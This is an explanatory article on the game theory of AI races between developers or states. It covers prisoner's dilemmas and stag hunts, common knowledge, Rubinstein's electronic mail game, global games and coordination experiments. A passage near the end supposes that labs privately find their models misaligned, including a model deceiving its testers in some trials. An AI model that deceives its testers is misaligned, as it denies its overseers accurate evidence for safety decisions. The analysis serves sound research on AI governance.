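# Common knowledge of danger and the negative value of public information in AI races

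## What is common knowledge, and when is an AI race a stag hunt?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states try to build more capable AI systems before their rivals do. Hurrying makes the systems less safe because developers have less time to test them and learn how to control them, and many of the people in the race say so openly. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation of why they carry on. Each developer may see the danger but doubt that its rivals see it or will act on it. If so, a public statement or a visible accident might change what rivals expect of one another in a way that private evidence cannot.

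Public information can also do harm. Economists measure its value to a player as the change in that player's expected payoff after everyone has adjusted to the news, and in some games this value is negative for every player. Whether news of danger helps or hurts therefore depends on which game the developers are playing, and people who study AI races disagree about that.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

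A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, whatever they believe about what the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows about the delay, but each may think that nobody else does. Then one student tells the whole class that the instructor told him about it. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the delay is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

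The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently published his own definition in 1976. David Hume had raised the underlying concern in 1740, arguing that people can act together only if they know what behavior to expect from one another. Rival AI developers also need to predict each other's conduct. Knowledge of the danger matters to a developer partly for its own sake and partly as a clue to what its rival will do.

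### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A game can have one equilibrium or several, and the dispute over AI races is largely about how many equilibria they have.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In the story behind the name, two suspects are questioned separately, and each does better by betraying the other rather than staying silent. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, and the suspects would reach it even if each knew what the other was thinking.

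A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other does, because a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both catching rabbits. Both hunters prefer the first, but they may still end up with rabbits if neither is sure enough that the other will hunt the stag.

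Hunting stag makes sense only for a hunter who is sure enough that the other will do the same. One benchmark for "sure enough" is risk dominance. The risk-dominant choice is the one that is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits. When a rabbit is nearly as good as half a stag, hunting rabbits can be risk-dominant even though both hunters would eat better if they hunted the stag together.

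### A game with two developers

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two developers each choose either to restrain (hold back for safety) or to race (develop at full speed). If both restrain, each gets 6. If there were no danger, a lone racer would get 10 and its rival 0, and two racers would get 4 each. But if one or both race, there is a probability q, the danger level, of a catastrophe that leaves each with −10 instead.

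Weighting each result by its probability gives the expected payoffs:

- a lone racer gets 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q;
- a lone restrainer gets 0(1 − q) − 10q = −10q;
- each of two racers gets 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q.

If a developer is certain that its rival will restrain, restraint yields 6 and racing yields 10 − 20q, so racing is better when q is below 0.2. If it is certain that the rival will race, racing yields 4 − 14q and restraint yields −10q. Racing is then better by 4(1 − q), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. So when q is below 0.2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is above 0.2, each developer wants to match the other, and the game is a stag hunt.

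Real developers are certain of neither. Let x be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is worth 6x − 10q(1 − x), and racing is worth (10 − 20q)x + (4 − 14q)(1 − x). Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the required confidence, the lowest probability at which a developer does best to restrain:

x* = (1 − q) / (4q)

| Danger level q | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Each of two racers | Required confidence x* |
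|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | no confidence is enough |
| 0.1 | 8 | −1 | 2.6 | no confidence is enough |
| 0.2 | 6 | −2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | −3.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −5 | −3 | 0.25 |

The required confidence falls as the danger grows. It passes one half at q = 1/3, and above that level restraint is the risk-dominant choice. Between 0.2 and 1/3 the developers are in an awkward range, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the best result for both, yet a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race. A danger level of 0.25 lies in that range. The full game there looks like this, with the row developer's payoff first in each cell:

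| q = 0.25 | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 6, 6 | −2.5, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, −2.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With x* at 0.75, a developer that gives its rival a 70 percent chance of restraining will race, because its expected payoff is 3.65 from racing and 3.45 from restraint. It may race even if it knows exactly how dangerous racing is. If it suspects that the rival puts the danger at only 0.1, it expects the rival to race, so it races too. Private evidence of danger can therefore fail to prevent a race even when both developers have it.

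Common knowledge of the danger removes that suspicion, but it does not guarantee that the developers will avoid a race. At q = 0.25, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so two fully informed developers could still both race. At q = 0.1, common knowledge makes no difference, because each developer would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

### Which game is the AI race?

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether a company would still race if it were certain that the others had slowed down. Commentators often call it a prisoner's dilemma without asking this. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, for an international framework that could limit the speed of AI development. They said that intense competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. The Chinese news site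 凤凰网, relaying an Axios report in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But the fear of slowing down alone is just as strong in a stag hunt. In the table above, the lone restrainer gets −2.5, the worst result available. The signatories' complaint is therefore compatible with either game.

The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes two people who think restraint is unstable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments alert enough to fear advanced AI would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each side would be tempted to break out of any arms control agreement. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas people who fear AI think that building it and "firing" it are the same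 act. A side that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most or all cognitive tasks. The essay argues that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas but turn into stag hunts as the damage accumulates and the same players meet again. It considers the AGI dilemma "permanent" because a lead in AGI compounds instead of wearing out, there may be only one round, and outsiders can't see when a safety culture is failing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which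 mutual cooperation yields the most growth and mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

On the other side, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Most of the disagreement is about how big the prize is, how bad losing is, and how racing affects the risk.

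*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the simplest formula for when the race becomes a stag hunt. The probability of catastrophe must exceed W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both measured from a world in which nobody builds the system. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. This answers Ash, whose figure of 50 percent holds only for someone who thinks the gain and the loss are equally large. The same formula applies to the two-developer game, where gains and losses are measured from the payoff of 6 for mutual restraint. Winning alone adds 4 and catastrophe subtracts 16, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2.

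The boundary depends heavily on the stakes. Raising the lone racer's safe payoff from 10 to 20 moves it from 0.2 to 0.47. Keeping that payoff at 10 but making the catastrophe −100 lowers it to about 0.04. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and still be playing different games. How the prize compares with the catastrophe is also partly a matter of taste. One reader of the essay objects that a decision-maker who hopes AI will conquer aging may value winning very highly, which would push the boundary up.

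Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that winning the race is worth less than racers assume. They start with the payoffs as racers see them, where each side gets 3 if neither races, 4 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 2 if both race. They then cut the 2 to 1, because racing multiplies catastrophic risks, and the 4 to 3, because a winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data center, and a small lead may confer no decisive power. Only the cut from 4 to 3 affects which game this is, and it puts the players exactly on the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Racing and holding back now give the same payoff against a restrained rival, as they do at q = 0.2 in the two-developer game, where restraint requires complete certainty that the rival will hold back too. They warn against reading much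 into the numbers beyond their order, and they note that extinction may be far worse than losing to a rival. Still, the revised table supports restraint much less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

**How bad it is to lose.** Fear of a rival's victory drives much of the case for racing. But as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out, the boundary between the two games does not depend on how bad losing is, because a developer whose rival restrains is in no danger of losing. A worse loss instead raises x*, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will restrain before it is worth restraining too. Suppose that in the two-developer game a lone restrainer whose rival wins safely gets −4 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged. At q = 0.25, its expected payoff falls from −2.5 to −5.5 and x* rises from 0.75 to about 0.86, but the race is still a stag hunt.

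Katzke and Futerman describe a case of this kind, in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. If the United States cares above all about survival, it will build, and it would abstain only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from the same logic that inspections can be far from perfect and still support a treaty. A state never needs to be certain that its rival will cooperate before it abstains, and the probability it needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing.

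Aschenbrenner argues that the power of the technology makes restraint unstable. Katzke and Futerman draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would be strong enough to destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and rivals would have reason to go to war to stop it, so the danger grows with the prize. This is plausible, but it does not settle the matter by itself, because a larger prize also raises how dangerous racing must be before a racer would prefer to hold back if its rivals did. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes that the "permanent" dilemma would become a stag hunt if racers were likely to lose control of what they built and the evidence for this became common knowledge among them.

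It also matters whose racing creates the risk. In the two-developer game one racer is as dangerous as two, so a developer gains no safety by holding back while its rival races. Suppose instead that one racer creates a danger of 0.25 and two create 0.5. Each of two racers then gets −3 and a lone restrainer gets −2.5, and restraint is best whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a harmony game, and it requires no trust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar in a richer model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, pacing (deliberately slowing capabilities) is also an equilibrium, and at high risk it is the only one. The leader determines the danger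 for both firms and can lower it by pausing, at least until its rival catches up.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary several of these assumptions at once. In their model of two states, a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on the harm from losing control, the winner's advantage, the gap between the rivals and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They find a harmony region, a stag-hunt region and a region where racing is the only stable outcome. The racing region is largest when the rivals are nearly level. In a fourth region, which cannot occur in symmetrical games, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. A smaller winner's advantage and moderate uncertainty both make more room for a pause. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks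 limited, though they think it is growing as perceptions of the risk change. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

### The RAND model and the role of common knowledge

The most direct link between these games and common knowledge comes from a RAND paper. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives A and the other receives B, and if either accelerates, both lose c. A country that stays on the baseline path while its rival accelerates has a probability s, below one half, of being the one that develops AGI.

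Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − s)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both countries prefer mutual care. For example, if arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second and s is 0.3, the gain is 2, so restraint can be stable only if c exceeds 2.

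In the paper's repeated version of the game, AGI arrives after an unknown number of rounds, and countries earn ordinary returns until then. Careful development can be stable even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided its returns in the meantime are high enough. The threat of permanent acceleration after any breach can also help, if each country can detect a breach.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a winner-takes-all race and finds that a catastrophe that strikes everyone does not deter racing, however large it is. The loss appears identically in the payoffs of leader and follower, so it cancels when a player compares the two. The same thing happens in the two-developer game. Against a racing rival, restraint yields −10q and racing yields 4(1 − q) − 10q. The −10q cancels, so racing is always the better choice, even at q = 0.5,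 where it leaves each developer with −3. RAND's shared loss also cancels once the rival accelerates.

So the two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tan assumes a race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, while Abraham and colleagues begin before the countries have chosen. Danger deters a developer that expects its rival to hold back, but not one that expects its rival to race. Which expectation is realistic depends on the facts, and those have been changing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, citing modest government investment and the free movement of talent between laboratories. A year later, *Pacing the Frontier* described competition too intense for any company to resist alone.

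Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favoring acceleration until countries build coordination mechanisms on common knowledge of the global risks. They argue that aligned interests are not enough, because in every version of their game a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. They therefore call for ways to share information and verify commitments. The conclusion fits the structure of a stag hunt, but it is an interpretation of the model rather than a result derived from it, because both countries in the model already have the same information and the same view of the risks. Abraham and colleagues list private information and differing perceptions among the extensions still to be worked out.

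## Why can private evidence of danger fail to sustain restraint?

In the two-developer game at q = 0.25, a developer needs to be at least 75 percent sure that its rival will restrain. Learning how large the danger is does not give it that confidence, and exchanging messages about the danger with its rival may not either. The rival can confirm that the first message arrived, and the developer can confirm the confirmation. After a few rounds, both know the danger, know that the other knows it, and know that the other knows that they know it. Even so, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that such an exchange can be worthless, however many messages get through.

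### The coordinated attack problem

Rubinstein's game is related to a puzzle from computer science. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, describe two generals on opposite hilltops with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at dawn and the enemy is unprepared, but lose if the enemy is prepared or only one attacks. The first general knows whether the enemy is unprepared, but he can tell the second only by messenger, and any messenger may get lost.

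Suppose the generals insist on a plan under which neither ever attacks alone. The second general can't attack until he hears the news. The first therefore can't attack until he hears that the second has heard it, the second can't attack until he knows that this confirmation arrived, and so on without end. No such plan ever produces an attack.

A sensible general would accept a weaker condition. If both generals can commit to a plan beforehand, they can do almost as well as with perfect communication. The first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks if he receives a single message. The first general will attack alone if the message is lost, but this is rare when messengers are reliable. The problem returns when the generals, like rival AI developers, each decide for themselves when the time comes to act. A general who has received no reply may decide not to attack,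 and the other general can foresee this.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein added probabilities and payoffs to this problem. In a version for two developers, A and B, the danger level is either 0.1 or 0.25, with equal prior probability, and only A learns which. If it is 0.25, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability e = 0.1. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses whether to restrain or race.

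1. If the danger is 0.1, A races, because racing is then better whatever B does.
2. If B receives nothing, either the danger is 0.1 or A's message went astray. These have prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, so B thinks it 10 times as likely that the danger is 0.1 and A is racing. B races.
3. If A learns that the danger is 0.25 but gets no reply, either its own message went astray, with probability e, or B's confirmation did, with probability (1 − e)e. The probability that its own message was the one lost is e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), or about 0.53. In that case B has heard nothing and races. A can therefore be at most 47 percent confident that B will restrain, and it needs 75 percent. Even at 47 percent, racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 1.5. A races.
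4. If B has received one message but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same odds. With probability 0.53 its confirmation went astray, so A got no reply and races. B races too.

Each further message only adds one step to the argument. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) gives the induction for a version with different payoffs. Both developers always race, even after learning from a thousand messages that the danger is 0.25.

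A more reliable connection does not help. With e at 0.01, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost, but 1/(2 − e) is still above one half, and A's confidence when it has no reply is still at most 0.497. The result also holds when there is little initial doubt about the danger. If both developers start out 95 percent sure that the danger is 0.25, and e is again 0.01, then B puts 84 percent on a danger of 0.1 when it hears nothing. So it races, and racing spreads up the chain as before.

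The developers would have been better off in that case if neither could learn anything. With only their shared starting beliefs, they would face an average danger of about 0.24, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium worth 6 to each. Once A learns the truth and the computers start exchanging messages, the only equilibrium is worth about 0.6 to each.

The confirmations cause restraint to fail. If B's computer sends none, A expects silence and learns nothing from it, so A stays 90 percent confident that its message arrived. That is above 75 percent, so there is an equilibrium in which A restrains whenever the danger is 0.25 and B restrains whenever it receives the message. This equilibrium exists for any e up to 0.25. Morris and Shin call the endless exchange of confirmations foolish for this reason, though they add that people often cannot choose how information reaches them.

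### When even odds are enough

The argument depends on the required confidence being above one half. If A learns that the danger is 0.4 instead of 0.25, the required confidence x* falls to 0.375. When A has sent a message and received no reply, it is still 47 percent confident that B received the message. If B restrains whenever it has received one, restraining gives A an expected payoff of 0.7, against 0.1 from racing. The chain of reasoning therefore fails at its third step, and there is an equilibrium in which both developers restrain as soon as B has heard the news. This equilibrium exists for any e up to 0.4. Both developers racing is also still an equilibrium.

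Private evidence is therefore sometimes strong enough to sustain restraint. It fails at 0.25 because each developer needs much better than even odds before it restrains, and an unanswered message leaves that developer with slightly worse than even odds.

Two other changes would sustain restraint when the danger is 0.25. First, the developers could commit in advance to restrain on news of the danger. At that level of danger, A would then expect 5.15 and B 5.9, compared with 0.5 each from racing. Second, a penalty for racing alone that cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to −2.5, the same as the lone restrainer's, would reduce the required confidence to about 0.26.

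More realistic communication may not help, however. Morris and Shin describe a version in which the message always arrives, but after an uncertain delay, so neither general knows exactly when the other will move. Each prefers to wait until the other has probably started, so neither ever moves. Two developers that each want 75 percent confidence would have the same problem. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) finds the same result with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, which better describes an industry whose companies talk in pairs and small groups.

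### Small errors in estimating the danger

Lost messages are a rather contrived source of doubt. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) obtained a similar result without messages by studying global games, in which each player sees the state of the world with a small private error. They proved that, in games with two players and two choices, players who rule out bad choices step by step end up with the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink toward zero.

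Suppose each developer estimates the danger with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.01. A developer whose estimate is below 0.2 races whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is 0.21 would hold back only if it were at least 94 percent confident that its rival would too. But there is a 24 percent chance that the rival's estimate is below 0.2, so this developer also races. That gives a developer with a slightly higher estimate a reason to race. The first three rounds of this reasoning extend racing to estimates of about 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24, and later rounds extend it close to 1/3.

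The cutoff stops rising at 1/3 because a developer exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower estimate. It therefore gives a probability of one half to its rival holding back, which is just enough to justify holding back itself when the danger is 1/3. Making the errors smaller does not bring the cutoff down to 0.2. When errors are small, two developers with estimates of 0.25 are both practically certain that the danger is above 0.2, and each is practically certain that the other knows this, but they still race. Morris and Shin (2000) stress in *Global Games*, a survey of such models, that the possibility of a state in which one choice is always best can determine behavior even far from that state.

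Above 1/3, the result is weaker than textbook versions suggest. In the standard examples, each choice is best in some state whatever the other player does, so the reasoning can start from both extremes and leaves one outcome in each state. In the two-developer game, it can start only from low estimates of danger, because racing remains the best reply to a racing rival however high the estimate. For restraint to be the only outcome above 1/3, a developer would have to be willing to stop at some danger level whatever its rival did. That could happen if a second racer added enough to the danger, as in the harmony game described earlier.

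| Danger level q | Outcomes if q is common knowledge | Outcomes with small private errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.2 to 1/3 | Both race or both restrain | Both race |
| Above 1/3 | Both race or both restrain | Both race or both restrain; only restraint if some danger level would stop a developer whatever its rival did |

Common knowledge of the danger therefore changes what is possible only in the range from 0.2 to 1/3, where it allows restraint but does not guarantee it.

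### Common p-belief

The developers don't need exact common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with a probability p. A fact is common p-belief between two developers if both believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that both believe it, and so on without end.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) explains how to establish common p-belief without checking each level of belief separately. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, both developers assign probability at least p to its having happened and at least p to the fact in question. The arrival of A's single unconfirmed message is such an event for p = 0.9. B is certain that the message arrived, A is 90 percent sure, and both know that the danger is 0.25, so the danger is common 0.9-belief.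 When the computers exchange confirmations, however, the danger is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

The p needed for restraint is the required confidence x*. If both developers know the danger for themselves, restraint at q = 0.25 can be an equilibrium whenever the danger is common 0.75-belief. A developer that also had to allow for the danger being only 0.1 would need slightly more confidence, about 0.78.

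Common p-belief is much easier to achieve when p, the required confidence, is below one half. Let 1 − δ be the prior probability that both developers know the danger is 0.4. A theorem of Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris then implies that this fact is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). If p is 0.375 and δ is 0.02, that probability is at least 95 percent, however the developers get their information, provided they share the same prior. There is no such guarantee when p is one half or more, because a fact can be almost certain beforehand and still never become common 0.5-belief.

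Common p-belief is a stronger condition than a chain of confident beliefs about beliefs. In such a chain, A might believe that B believes that A believes in the danger, each time with high probability, and B might believe the same about A. Morris shows that these chains can hold almost all the time while the danger is never common p-belief for any p above one half. This is possible because common p-belief requires each developer to be confident of several things at once, and a person can be 90 percent sure of each of two claims without being 90 percent sure of both.

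Common p-belief also works better for simple choices than for finely graded ones. In another example from Morris and Shin's 1996 paper, two people want to meet at one end of a long street in dry weather and at the other end in wet weather, and either may stop anywhere along it. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. The weather is common p-belief with p close to 1, but in every equilibrium they meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Developers that mainly wanted to match each other's speed could have similar trouble with a rule that tied the exact pace of development to the exact level of danger, while a rule with two settings would require less certainty about what the others believe.

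### How much of this would hold for real developers?

People do not usually reason through a hundred steps before answering an email. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, imagines the generals explaining to their queen that they didn't attack because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. Subjects in laboratory experiments often coordinate after a few messages, and Lederman regards their behavior as perfectly rational. He blames the paradox on the model's assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge between them.

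He drops that assumption in a version of the electronic mail game with e set to 0.1, and his probabilities also apply to the two developers. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A restrains as soon as it learns of the danger. Otherwise, A restrains only if it has received a confirmation. After one message, B's confidence that A will restrain is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.79, which is enough for B to restrain. The more cautious type of A can therefore expect B to restrain, and does so itself once it has received a reply.

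Less careful reasoning can have the same effect. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, studies players who skip steps in the argument or lose count of the messages. If both developers treat any count of five or more as "many", a developer who reaches "many" can be at least 90 percent confident that the other has too, so both can hold back. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, shows more generally that when players reason to a limited depth, very high levels of beliefs about beliefs no longer affect the prediction.

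These are good reasons to reject the claim that a thousand messages are useless, but they apply much less to developers that have exchanged none. Lederman's solution also requires someone whom others expect to show restraint without waiting for assurance. If each developer instead starts by assuming that its rival will race, as in Tan's model, it will race too, however many steps ahead it thinks.

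Limits on how far people reason also do little to sustain restraint when estimates of the danger are rough. With errors of 0.01, it takes four rounds of reasoning before a developer whose estimate is 0.25 decides to race, and many people would have stopped reasoning by then. With errors of 0.05, it takes two rounds. People who study AI disagree about the probability of catastrophe by far more than 0.05.

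Another objection is that the outcome depends on the kind of error. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that when a game has several reasonable outcomes, some small change in what players believe about one another's beliefs can make any one of them the only outcome. They illustrate this with a version of the electronic mail game that replaces the state in which the safe choice is always best with one in which the risky choice is always best. The risky choice then spreads up the chain. For the developers, this would mean replacing the possibility that the danger is 0.1 with the possibility that it is so great that either would choose restraint even if its rival raced.

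So global games do not prove that private information always leads to racing in the band from 0.2 to 1/3. But a cascade of racing is easier to start than a cascade of restraint. Racing can spread from a 5 percent doubt even when the connection is nearly perfect. Restraint can spread at q = 0.25 only if a developer that gets no reply thinks it at least 75 percent likely that its last message was lost, which requires e to be at least two thirds. Weinstein and Yildiz also acknowledge that their reversed example works only because it gives the alternative state a large prior probability. An analyst who knows little about how developers form their beliefs can't rule out restraint, but ordinary small doubts favor racing.

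Lederman goes further in *Uncommon Knowledge*, arguing that people looking at the same object, or discussing something openly, don't have common knowledge of it or even any approximation to it, and suggesting that people never do. If he is right, people don't have common p-belief either, and must coordinate some other way. The developers' payoffs would be unaffected, so each would still need the same confidence in the other, but that confidence could come from habit, reputation or a guess about what any sensible company would do, rather than from common knowledge.

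### Two laboratories with unpublished findings

Suppose two AI labs each discover in private tests that their models are misaligned, meaning the models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each lab raises its estimate of the danger from 0.1 to 0.25, and neither publishes its results. Whether they can sustain restraint depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other has found the same thing.

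Suppose the danger is 0.1 or 0.25 with equal probability, and each laboratory's tests give a yes-or-no result. The tests detect the higher danger independently with probability d and never give a false alarm. A laboratory that has found the problem then believes with probability d that its rival has found it too. If d is 0.8, the laboratories can show restraint without communicating, because whenever both find the problem, that fact is common 0.8-belief. If d is 0.6, both race even when both have found the problem.

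Real findings are seldom so clear-cut. A model might deceive its testers in some fraction of trials, and two laboratories could interpret the same fraction differently. This situation is closer to the game with private errors, in which both laboratories race at any estimate below about 1/3. Similar tests and close contact between researchers would help each laboratory guess what the other has seen, but would not reveal what the other's managers had concluded.

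One laboratory could tell the other about its evidence. At q = 0.25, a single message is enough if the sender is at least 75 percent sure that the decision-makers will receive and believe it. Convincing them may be harder than reaching them, because a developer that means to race does better if its rival restrains, and so would gain by exaggerating the danger. A rival that knows this has reason to discount a warning sent without evidence, and the sender has reason to expect that. Test results that the rival can check for itself would be more convincing.

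If the findings put the danger at 0.4, even odds that its rival has reached the same conclusion are enough for a laboratory to restrain itself, provided it expects a rival that has seen the danger to restrain itself too.

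## Do people in experiments need common knowledge to coordinate?

Experimenters have paid people to play coordination games, varying what the players know about one another's information, to test whether people can coordinate on private evidence alone. In most of these experiments, public information made people more willing to take a risk on a partner. But the effect ranged from very large to barely detectable, and in one experiment private messages worked better than a public announcement.

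### The butcher and the baker

Thomas et al. (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, offered participants a stag hunt. They could work alone for a certain profit or work with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. In the story that went with the game, the participant was a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, and the partner was a butcher who would make hot dogs only if the price was high enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes four ways in which the players could learn the price:

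- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the baker, who had no sign that the butcher knew.
- **Second-order knowledge:** the baker also learned that the butcher knew the price, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew it.
- **Third-order knowledge:** the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but not that the baker knew that he knew.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

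Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* describes four experiments with 1,033 people in all. About 10 percent of participants with private knowledge and just under half of those with shared knowledge of either kind tried to work together, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Kyle Thomas, quoted by the blog New Savanna (2015), put the rates at about 15 percent with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge.

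If AI developers behaved like these bakers, a public announcement that the danger is 0.25 would be enough for restraint, because each developer needs to be 75 percent confident that the other will hold back and would be 85 percent confident. With private messages, each would be only 50 percent confident, which is too little at that level of danger but more than enough if the danger were 0.4. But the participants had different payoffs, so their rates are at best a rough guide to how developers would behave.

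The same group has since studied other situations, including charitable giving and whether bystanders help a stranger. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reviews this work and reports that people consistently choose differently when they have common knowledge.

None of this proves that the participants were reasoning about one another's beliefs. A public signal might prompt people to act together without such reasoning, as the full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) raises this possibility and tests it with stories and cartoons.

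In the first study, 60 people read about events such as a car crash, which two neighbors either saw together or learned about separately. They then rated how certain they were that one neighbor held various beliefs. When the neighbors had seen the event together, the average rating was 87.7 out of 100 for a belief that the event had happened and 72.5 for a belief with six layers of "she knows that I know". Participants also judged a belief described in a sentence with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow. After a public event, 63 percent thought this belief was justified, compared with 23 percent when only one neighbor knew that the other knew.

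In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. When the guards could see each other, 89.5 percent of participants inferred common knowledge, compared with 17.5 percent when they could not. So people infer common knowledge from public events, and a minority also infer it where there is none. These participants were judging stories, though, and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

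### An illusion of common knowledge

Bolander and colleagues attached a large financial penalty to that mistake. In their game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. Both want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Online players started with $10. A player who was fully confident lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to the office, and $9.21 if they made different choices.

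Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to consider that their colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to consider that their colleague may arrive at 8:50 and be worried about a 9:00 arrival, and so on back to the earliest arrival time. So it is never common knowledge that there is time for coffee. The two players can always stay together only by going to the office every day, which would leave each with $9.80 after ten rounds.

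The 680 online players kept an average of $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished with any money. Players went to the canteen about half the time when they arrived at 8:50 and about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40. In Denmark, 122 students who played without real money behaved similarly. When questioned after the game, fewer than 4 percent of participants recognized that no arrival time was safe. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 percent said it would be common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00.

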